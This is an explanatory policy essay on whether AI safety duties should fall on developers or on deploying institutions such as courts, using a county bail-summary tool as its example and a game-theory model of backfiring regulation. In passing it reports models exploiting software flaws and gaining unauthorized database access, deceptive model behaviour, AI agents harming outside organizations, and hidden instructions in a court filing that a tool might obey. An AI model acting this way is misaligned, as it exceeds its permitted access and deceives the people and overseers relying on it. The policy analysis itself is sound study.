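# Placing AI Safety Duties on the Institutions That Deploy AI

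## Who builds, sells and uses an AI tool, and where a duty can be placed

An AI safety duty is a legal obligation to test, limit, supervise or report on an AI system in order to reduce the harm it does. Lawmakers have placed most duties concerning advanced AI on developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They could instead place duties on the courts, government agencies, election offices and schools that use AI tools in their own work. A court, for example, would have to put certain safeguards in place before using a tool, and more capable tools would require more safeguards.

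In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They mainly advise lawmakers to be precise about the harm they want to stop and the actor best placed to stop it. That actor could be one of more kinds than the phrase "AI company" suggests.

### From developer to county court

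Suppose a county court buys a product to help with bail hearings. The product reads the police report, the criminal record and the notes of an interview with the defendant, then writes the judge a one-page summary with a recommendation to release or detain. The vendor that sells the product rents access to a general-purpose model that another company, the developer, trained. The developer has probably never heard of the county.

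The developer chooses what data the model is trained on and which requests it is trained to refuse. Before release, it runs general tests, such as how well the model writes software or whether it could help someone make a pathogen. It holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy, and it can change or withdraw the model. The developer has no test of how the model performs in this county's bail hearings and no particular reason to write one.

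The vendor controls the product. It writes the instructions that go to the model with every case, decides which databases the model can read, and sets permissions for what the software may do without a person's approval. Even small design choices affect whether people check the output. Summaries are easy to check when each statement links to a page of the file, and will mostly go unchecked otherwise. The tool is the combination of model, instructions, data access and permissions, so two vendors can build very different tools on the same model.

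The court controls the use. It chooses whether the tool works on bail or only on scheduling, and whether it may draft, recommend, decide, or file the order itself. It decides who checks the summaries, how long they get for each one, and whether the defense lawyer sees the recommendation. The court can also find out afterwards whom it released and who failed to return to court, which neither company would learn unless somebody told them.

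Legal writing on this chain uses the word "deployer" in several ways. Here, a deployer, or deploying institution, is the body that uses a tool in its own work and under its own authority, which in the example is the court. Curl and Rozenshtein's "application deployer" is the vendor, the company that turns a model into a product. Their map has seven stages, from chip designers to end users, with no separate stage for a court. A court would fall in the last stage, along with people who use a chatbot at home.

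Suppose the summary attributes someone else's conviction to a defendant. A more reliable model might not have made the mistake, a better product would have exposed it, and a clerk with ten minutes to check would have caught it. Curl and Rozenshtein point lawmakers to a principle from the economics of law, that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They would hold the vendor responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, and the user for sophisticated misuse that the vendor could not have anticipated. The developer also bears some responsibility, because a weakness in a model can affect every application built on it. But a developer cannot foresee every setting in which others will use a general-purpose model, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that interventions become less precise the further up the supply chain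 they are applied.

### Capability thresholds

The idea that safeguards should tighten with capability comes from the developers' side of the chain. A capability threshold requires specific safeguards once a model can do a specific thing. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a primer on such "if-then commitments". In its example, the tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious person step-by-step advice that creates a substantial chance of their producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice. The developer must also store the weights securely enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do these things should not release the model, or even keep it.

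Part of the commitment's appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous ability next year and people who expect it never can both sign. The second group expects to have to do little more than some testing.

By 2024 three developers had published frameworks along these lines. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, and promised to release only those that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Anthropic defined a ladder of "AI safety levels", modeled on the levels that govern laboratories handling dangerous organisms, with stricter security at each step. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but at that time left the matching safeguards to case-by-case judgment. These were voluntary promises about models that did not yet exist. Anthropic has since treated one of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the company's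 threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026).

Testers working to a threshold have to look for a model's best performance, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better prompt or extra tools. They also leave a margin, so that safeguards start when a model gets near the threshold. The threshold therefore measures capability, meaning what a model can do when someone uses it well. The county court has at least as much interest in reliability, or how often the summary is wrong in everyday use. A model can cross a very high capability threshold and still attribute convictions to the wrong person, so a rule for courts can't simply copy the developers' thresholds.

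### What the law asks of developers

California was the first state to turn such promises into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents it as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the arrangement as one in which the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims.

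New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The text published by the New York State Senate covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must explain in its framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what mitigations follow. The law therefore requires if-then commitments but lets each company write both the thresholds and the mitigations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act set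 those caps at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The New York duties do not take effect until January 1, 2027. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

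These laws place no duties on anyone in the county courthouse. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which is something a developer does. A large developer can still argue under the act that another person or entity was responsible for a harm. Both states impose reporting duties on developers, but neither specifies how safe a model has to be. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, and the state's new laws on AI auditors do not require any developer to hire one.

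*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, a case many people would expect a safety law to catch. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regarded its narrower scope as a mistake, according to the same article. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have since proposed a bill that would put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

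The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra scrutiny at 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's. According to Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*, EU authorities can also designate a model below the threshold, case by case, because of its capabilities. This is a capability trigger in enacted law, but the resulting duties fall on the developer. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the act as adopted gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

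The US federal government has no equivalent statute. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (DWT, 2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the administration then moved toward oversight of its own. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model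 at the government's request. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026), so it remains hard to judge from outside how voluntary this oversight is.

If the county court's vendor had built its tool on one of the models withdrawn in June, the tool would have changed or stopped working in the middle of a court term because of events further up the chain that had nothing to do with bail.

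### Binding the institution

The institution-side proposal would instead place the duty on the court, because the court chose how to use the tool and holds the authority. Before the first hearing, the court might have to write an impact assessment, a study of whom the tool could harm and what the court will do about it. It might also have to test the tool on its own past cases, which is called local validation. If a later version could do more, for example by moving from summaries to recommendations that judges nearly always accept, the court would have to take further precautions, perhaps by bringing in an outside assessor.

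Only parts of this scheme exist in law. EU and Colorado legislators have written some duties for deployers, based on what an institution uses a tool for. No enacted law appears to include the other half of the scheme, which would raise an institution's duties as the measured capability of its tool rises.

Public bodies are a special case because they hold legal power over people who cannot go elsewhere. Someone who distrusts a bank's lending software can, in principle, apply to another bank, but a defendant can't pick another county's court and a voter can't register with a rival election office. A court may drop a vendor whose tool is poor, but it won't lose defendants by using that tool. The ordinary commercial pressure to use good tools is therefore weak, even though a mistake can put a person in jail. The line between public and private isn't perfectly clean, since the only hospital in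 a rural county also has patients with nowhere else to go, although it can't jail them.

### Harm through decisions and harm by outsiders

Whether the proposal makes sense depends heavily on which harm it is meant to reduce.

One kind of harm comes through an institution's own decisions. Judges across the United States have for years used COMPAS, a product that scores defendants' risk, in sentencing, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite it as a standing example of worries about racial and gender bias. They also note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with each other. Somebody has to choose among them, and it seems this should be the body that answers for the sentence rather than a software company. Curl and Rozenshtein add that dropping the tool is not automatically the safe choice, because human judges have biases too.

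The other kind comes from outsiders who misuse a model, such as a novice who wants a pathogen or a criminal who wants help breaking into a company's network. They need access to a capable model but not to a court, school or agency, so the obstacles they face are the developer's work on refusals, monitoring and the security of the weights. A county that runs its bail program carefully does not make the novice's task any harder.

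The developer laws deal almost entirely with harm caused by outsiders or by models that escape control. New York defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. If a court detained the wrong people for years on a tool's advice, one hearing at a time, the harm would fall well outside that definition.

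Some harms depend on both the developer and the court. A litigant could hide instructions to the AI in a court filing, and the tool might follow them when it reads the file. Singer and colleagues also report that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so a tool can do damage that no outsider asked for. In both cases the damage depends partly on the model's weaknesses, which the developer has to fix, and partly on how much of its records system the court lets the tool reach.

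## The arguments for and against making the institution responsible

The case for placing safety duties on courts, agencies and schools draws on a wider position known as use-based regulation. Its supporters want lawmakers to regulate what people do with AI and leave model training largely unregulated. John deVadoss's February 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, takes this position.

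The venture capital firm a16z compares AI to hammers, arguing that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer and that lawmakers see no need for a separate code on how to make one. The firm invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on development, so its analogy is worth examining closely. The analogy fits badly with software that can gain new abilities with each update and, given the right permissions, can act without a person operating it.

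Other writers reach a similar conclusion by asking what a regulator could test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) call general-purpose models a poor regulatory target, because one model can serve many purposes and a rule about the model may miss where the risk arises. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes the same point about certifying models before release. The certifier would have to foresee every setting a system might work in and every tool it might use, including tools not yet built. The commentary favors continuous evaluation in real use, closer to how governments supervise driving or medical practice. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw on several years of building DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies using the approach of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. They think hard guarantees from the technology are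 practically impossible, and they want legislation on use combined with monitoring by the companies themselves.

These arguments address what to regulate but don't settle who should carry the duty. "Use" could mean the vendor's product, the court's procedure or the habits of a single judge, so making the institution responsible requires further argument.

### Knowing the setting and knowing the model

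One argument for making the institution responsible is that it knows the setting where the AI is used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who treat AI as a technology comparable to electricity or the internet, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They approve of regulators' emphasis on use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. They agree with Curl and Rozenshtein that a developer cannot foresee every deployment, and add that it could not comply with a law requiring it to manage the risks of each one.

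They also describe a tool that Epic, a medical records company, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

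One objection is that a hospital, let alone a county court, cannot see inside a model. A buyer can at best see inputs and outputs, but these were enough to expose the sepsis tool's failures, since a hospital can count missed cases without knowing why the software missed them. A court could likewise compare a few hundred old files with the summaries a tool writes from them.

That reply works for common errors. If a tool makes a certain mistake once in every 20 files, a test on 300 files will almost certainly reveal it. If the mistake comes up once in 10,000 files, the same test has about a 3 percent chance of revealing it. Some faults may also stay hidden during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, which they regard as an engineering problem to address during development and after release. A county has no engineers for such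 work. The objection still holds for rare or concealed faults, and the duty to look for them must fall on someone with access to the model and many more cases to test it on.

### The least-cost avoider

Institutions may also be able to prevent many harms at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein refer lawmakers to the least-cost avoider principle, which comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work on accidents. If the law makes whoever could prevent an accident at the lowest cost pay for it, regardless of blame, that party will take any precaution that costs less than the harm. This keeps society's total cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible.

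Suppose the county court with the bail tool holds 5,000 bail hearings a year, and one summary in a hundred, or 50 a year, lists someone else's conviction as the defendant's. If a clerk who earns $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking each summary against the file, the checks cost the court $25,000 a year, or $500 for every error caught, assuming the clerk catches them all. A person can lose their job after a few days in jail, so the checks are probably worth the money.

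Suppose the vendor could link every statement in the summary to the page it came from, and that this would cut the check to two minutes. The clerk's time would then cost $5,000 a year. If the feature costs the vendor $200,000 to build and 400 courts use the product, that is a one-time cost of $500 per court. The vendor can clearly build the links at the lowest cost, but only the court can have someone use them to check the summary.

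So the principle assigns each precaution to whoever can take it at the lowest cost, rather than assigning each accident to one responsible party. The argument for binding institutions covers the precautions that only they can take, such as choosing the task, setting the authority level, giving staff time to check and following up on outcomes.

In theory, it matters less where the law first puts the duty, because a court with a legal duty could insist that its vendor build the links. A state court system buying for every county might succeed in this, but a rural county buying on its own would more likely get the vendor's standard contract.

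Making small buyers responsible could also lead them to repeat each other's work. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, counting school districts. If each one that buys a popular product has to investigate it from scratch, thousands of offices will pay for the same investigation, and many will get it wrong. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), written for the research organization Forethought, proposes remedies for US federal agencies that would also suit counties: fast-tracking products that have already passed vetting, letting one agency's authorization carry over to another, and agreeing on standard terms for AI contracts. Each office would then have to examine only what is specific to it, such as its own forms and population, though that testing would still cost money.

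Sharing an approval also carries a risk, because when 400 courts rely on the same one, a mistake in it affects them all. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that when many products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit that weakness in every product.

### Existing regulators and the reach of use-based rules

Governments could build on existing rules. Tech Policy Press published a case for use-based regulation that cites HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Congress passed it before algorithms were widespread in health care, and it still governs what AI tools may do with patient data. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. It led to new market curbs,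 such as circuit breakers that halt trading, and these apply whatever software a trader uses.

One argument for making the deploying institution responsible is that existing regulators know their field and often have powers to inspect and punish. This argument is strongest for hospitals and banks, which have long answered to outside supervisors. Courts largely supervise themselves, and county election offices have no close equivalent of a bank examiner. Lawmakers would first have to decide who regulates many of the public bodies that hold the most power over individuals.

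Another objection is that duties on deployers could cover too many institutions. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights the thesis that regulating by use or risk sounds friendlier to business but often produces far broader rules. New York's law on frontier models places its heavier duties on very few large developers. By contrast, a law on "AI in education" could bind every school district, including one that uses software only to sort bus routes.

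Drafting rules more narrowly would address part of this worry. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share it despite favoring a focus on use, note that risk can vary more between tasks in one field than between fields. An insurer might use AI to refuse claims or to read scanned forms, so a rule covering "insurance" would treat harmless work as dangerous. Lawmakers can instead name the decision they care about, such as detention or the refusal of benefits.

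The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a different challenge to use-based rules in a proposal to regulate large frontier developers as businesses, instead of regulating particular models or uses. The argument is that people disagree deeply about how dangerous advanced AI is, and that regulating the leading developers is most likely to give policymakers and the public the information to settle the disagreement. The proposal keeps a role for rules on use but gives them less emphasis. This seems right for the dangers it has in view, such as pathogen design, which a regulator would learn almost nothing about by visiting courthouses, but visits to OpenAI would reveal almost nothing about wrongful detentions.

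### Societal adaptation

Institutions may have to take precautions anyway, because capable models spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Capability-modifying interventions change which models exist, what they can do or who can get them. Adaptation takes those things as given and changes the rest of society so that the models do less damage. The paper compares the two approaches to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defenses.

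Their case for adaptation starts with the falling cost of training. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, governments find it harder to supervise them all, and would eventually have to supervise individual citizens. Safeguards on models are also unreliable because some developers release models without any, people with a copy of the weights can cheaply remove them, and weights can leak.

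Bernardi and colleagues then describe how harm develops. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Measures that *avoid* harm make the risky use less likely. Measures that *defend* against harm make the risky use less likely to succeed if it happens. *Remedies* limit the damage afterwards.

One of Bernardi and colleagues' worked examples concerns institutions that hand over decisions to AI. An institution may do this without intending any harm, because the tool seems cheaper or better on average. To avoid the harm, a government could keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of a new drug. To defend against it, an institution could have people review the AI's decisions before acting on them. As a remedy, it could remove a harmful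 system from its role and pool reports of failures with other institutions. A court could do nearly all of this itself. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim any particular one works.

Their election example spreads the work much more widely. To counter fake videos of candidates, lawmakers can make election interference a crime, platforms can label false content, and courts or governments can investigate or even rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. An election office would have a role even if it had never bought an AI tool.

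One objection is that outsiders who misuse AI never pass through the institution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is helping with marketing or with phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password. Mail filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the phishing email whoever wrote it. For biological weapons, they would put the defense where people buy dangerous materials.

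Their reply supports placing duties on parties other than the developer, but mostly for reasons that don't depend on whether those parties deploy AI. A company that sells DNA should screen its orders whether or not it uses AI, and a court should train its staff to recognize phishing because criminals want its records. Imposing duties on institutions when they adopt AI tools is therefore only one part of societal adaptation, the part that deals with harm through an institution's own decisions and systems.

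AI can cause harm before any institution is able to adopt it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point to incidents in which AI companies' own experiments with unreleased models harmed outside organizations. Rules on use by hospitals or courts would not have covered these experiments. The incidents shifted the views of Kapoor and Narayanan, two leading advocates of regulating use. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they call for AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and concede that their earlier essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

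### Slow adoption and compliance on paper

The remaining objection is that the duties could do harm by making agencies too cautious about adopting AI. Vaintrob is concerned that the US government is falling behind the private sector. In the figures available in early 2025, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. A civilian agency that adopts AI slowly gains little experience with it. After a crisis or public failure, it may then have to adopt a great deal at once, with less time for testing and fewer staff who understand what they are buying.

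Vaintrob also expects agencies to drop safeguards they lack the staff to carry out, especially in a crisis, when the safeguards matter most. Clumsy safeguards can be worse than none, because they use up effort and make an unsolved problem look solved. For example, a court might require a clerk to sign every AI summary but allow only thirty seconds for each, so the file would record human oversight that never really took place.

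Narayanan and Kapoor see danger in deploying government AI too hastily and in holding back. New York City released a chatbot, evidently without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law. But if governments hold back, people may ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare, with less accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who calls US agencies' excessive attachment to process a "procedure fetish".

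*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) classifies attitudes to AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. People who take only its power seriously tend to expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, while people who take only the obstacles seriously treat existing organizations as fixed and want technology adapted to them. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They value institutions as a source of stability but think institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They accept that delay can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. By this reasoning, a duty is worthwhile if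 it leads a court to learn how its bail decisions turn out, but not if it merely protects the old paperwork.

Vaintrob offers much of the best reply to the objection that these duties would slow adoption. Clear rules can speed up adoption in cautious organizations, because officials are less afraid to use AI when they know what is allowed. Safeguards should be easy to carry out, still make sense as AI improves, and survive a crisis. Agencies should keep the demanding ones for high-stakes uses. Lawmakers could also ask for evidence that is harder to fake than a signature, such as how often clerks catch errors that a supervisor has planted in a sample of summaries.

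The argument for speed is also stronger for some institutions than for others. Vaintrob worries mainly about a federal government too weak to respond to dangers created by AI. A bail court that waits two years to buy a summarizing tool doesn't weaken anyone's defenses, although if its backlog is long, some people will wait in jail for hearings that could have come sooner.

### Duties at both ends

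Few of these writers want to place all duties on either developers or deployers, and they disagree mostly about emphasis. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Howell says that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to measures aimed at models.

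Zexun Wang (2026) proposes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that developers should be subject to strong controls on what their most capable models can do, since they see dangerous abilities first. The organization that uses a tool should have the final say on whether a particular action goes ahead, because it knows the circumstances and will answer for the result. Wang calls the danger of leaving such decisions to the developer "authority without consequence". Wang has an interest in this conclusion, because he or she works for Ond Holdings and uses the paper to promote a control system of his or her own design. However, the public frameworks in the paper point in a similar direction. Guidance from Singapore, Japan and the US standards agency NIST puts much of the responsibility on organizations that use AI. The European Union puts more on developers and vendors, but also gives deployers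 duties.

In the county court, a layered scheme would make the developer test the model for dangerous abilities and rare faults, protect the weights, and warn its customers about known weaknesses. The vendor would have to build summaries that people can check and limit which records the tool can reach. The court would decide whether to use the tool for bail, test it on local files, give clerks time to read, and keep track of the people the court released and detained.

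Leaving out a layer would weaken the others, and in some formal models developers do less when only users have a duty. Even with every layer in place, the scheme depends on the parties sharing information. If the developer replaces the model overnight, the court will have tested a tool it no longer uses, and it will not know unless somebody has a duty to tell it. If a clerk finds that the tool confuses defendants who share a surname, the vendor and 399 other courts need to know. Without duties to share this information, each party could meet its own obligations and the same defendant could still go to jail on another person's record.

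## How a duty on the user alone can lower safety

A rule that binds only the last party in the supply chain can make a product less safe than it would be with no rule, because a developer that knows its customers must make the product safe may leave more of the work to them. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in July 2026, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) proved that this can happen in a simple model of two companies. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, quotes Laufer describing the rule as a tool for the developer to "offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist". If the result carries over to courts and schools, a modest duty on them could do harm.

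### The game

The theoretical model is a game between a developer, G, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, D, which adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. A regulator first announces a floor, the lowest level of safety it will accept from G, from D or from both. G then brings the AI model to safety level β₀. D sees what G has done and brings the product to its final level, β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

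The product brings in revenue r for each unit of final safety. G takes a share δ of the revenue and D takes the rest. Each company pays for the distance it moves the product, and because the costs are squared, each further step is more expensive than the last:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

In this example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. With no rule, D adds safety until any further increase would cost more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. G also adds 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue less 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

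Now the regulator requires D to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.45, which is below the 0.5 the product already reaches. If G does nothing, D has to raise safety from 0 to 0.45 alone, which costs 0.2025 and brings in 0.225. That leaves D a profit of 0.0225, slightly better than not delivering the product, so D still does it. G earns 0.225 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so G stops investing and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

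Without the rule, if G had done nothing, D would have added only its usual 0.25 and G would have earned only 0.125. The floor removes this penalty for idleness by requiring D to fill the gap.

If G does nothing, it earns half the floor on D, so G does better by doing nothing once the floor is above 0.375. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lowers safety, by at most a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and a floor above 0.5 raises safety.

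| Floor | G's investment | Final safety | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.30 on D | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 on D | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 1 on D | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on G | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on G and 1 on D | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule on D alone doubles safety when the floor is 1, but G invests only enough to keep D from dropping out and takes all the profit. If the floor is above 2, nobody makes the product.

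With floors on both companies, safety also reaches 1, and each company earns more than it did with no rule. The companies could not have achieved this just by promising each other to invest more. If G kept its promise and invested 0.5, D would earn more, 0.3125, by adding only 0.25. G would expect this and not invest 0.5. The rule makes each company's promise believable, which gives some theoretical support for placing duties on both.

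### How general the result is

Theorem 3.1 in the paper extends this example to every game of the same form in which safety is the only attribute, costs are quadratic, revenue is positive and both companies get a share of it. In each of these games, there is a floor on D that lowers safety and is below the level the companies would reach on their own.

The reason is easiest to see when the floor is just below that level. If D only just complies, G loses very little revenue but saves a sizeable part of its costs. The range of harmful floors shrinks as G's share of revenue falls. If G took a fifth of the revenue in the example above, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire.

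In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They proved that backfiring still occurs as long as the market alone would lead both companies to invest in both. Without this condition, the market might already leave the product with no safety, and a duty could not lower it further. The result holds when safety work lowers the cost of performance work, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by no more than a certain limit.

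They also simulated 105,651 combinations of floors with revenue split equally. Some combinations lowered safety, and others raised both companies' earnings. Floors on G alone never lowered safety. In another 49,686 games, they varied the split to test what would happen if the companies could negotiate it after learning of the rule. Some floors lowered safety under each of the three standard bargaining methods they tried.

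There is less evidence for cases with several specialists. Laufer and colleagues gave one example with three specialists, which could represent health care, law and finance, and set the same floor for all three. Safety fell in two of the three fields in the original version and in all three in the revised one. They did not prove a general result for this case, and they left open what happens when specialists compete or pay a fixed price instead of sharing revenue.

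The journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, cautions that its theorems show which outcomes are possible and that its numbers don't measure any current regulation. Yildirim's headline goes further than this, and even in the paper's game, many weak rules have no effect.

### A court buys a product

D in this game adapts the AI model and earns money when the product sells, so it resembles the vendor of a bail tool more than the court that buys one. To apply the game to a duty on the court, the vendor has to take G's place and move first, and the court has to move second. The question is then whether a vendor would cut back on safety because the court has a duty.

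In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares downstream rules to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks. The game has no equivalent, though, of a restaurant that throws away a third of its tomatoes and then probably pays less for them next time or finds another supplier. G's income depends only on how safe the finished product is, regardless of how much of the work D had to do.

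Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the payment differently and gets a different answer. One developer sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the developer and the firms can pay for more safety training. Each firm negotiates its fee after the developer has invested, and the fee depends on the model's value to the firm minus what the firm spends on safety. A developer that leaves more safety work to the firms therefore receives less money from them.

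In Tsoy's model, a safety floor on the firms never reduces the developer's investment and may increase it. The floor has no effect if it is below the level the firms already reach. Tsoy says the results differ from those of Laufer and colleagues because they use a simpler cost function and don't model competition and bargaining directly. Laufer and colleagues' simulations do include bargaining, but over shares of revenue rather than a fee that reflects the buyer's costs.

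The worked example gives a similar answer if only the payment changes. Suppose each unit of safety is worth 1 to the court, and the court pays the vendor half of the tool's value minus the court's own safety costs. With no rule, the vendor invests 0.25 and the court adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Requiring the court to ensure a total of at least 0.7 therefore changes nothing. If the required total is 0.9, the vendor raises its investment to 0.3, because each bit of work it saves the court is now worth more.

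A flat license fee also seems to remove the problem. The vendor then does just enough to make the court buy, and a rule that gives the court more work makes the sale harder, so the vendor would risk losing the sale if it cut back. It could cut back if the court were locked into a long contract, but then it would have had little reason to invest even before the rule. A fee per hearing is closer to the original game. The vendor earns more when the court trusts the tool with more cases, and a rule obliging the court to make the tool trustworthy would protect that income whatever the vendor did.

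Tsoy's result is limited by its assumptions that firms are identical, enforcement is perfect, and the harms are everyday errors rather than catastrophes. The firms in the model also lose money when something goes wrong, whereas a wrongful detention mostly harms the defendant. Tsoy finds that the developer may still invest less than would be best for the industry, because each firm bargains alone and doesn't pay for the benefit to the others. Four hundred county courts buying separately would have the same problem.

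### What kind of duty, and what kind of safety

Whether a duty backfires also depends on how the regulator writes it. The floor on D applies to the finished product, so G's work counts toward it and D has to make up any shortfall. Many of the duties proposed for courts are instead tasks, such as testing the tool on local files or having a clerk check each summary, which a court would have to do however good the product was when it arrived.

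In the worked example, a rule that made D add at least 0.3, whatever G did, would leave G's best choice at 0.25 and raise safety from 0.5 to 0.55. Under a task duty, the court must carry out the check even when a better product has made it nearly pointless, but the vendor has no reason to do less. A rule that let courts skip their checks if the tool met a set error rate would work much like the original floor.

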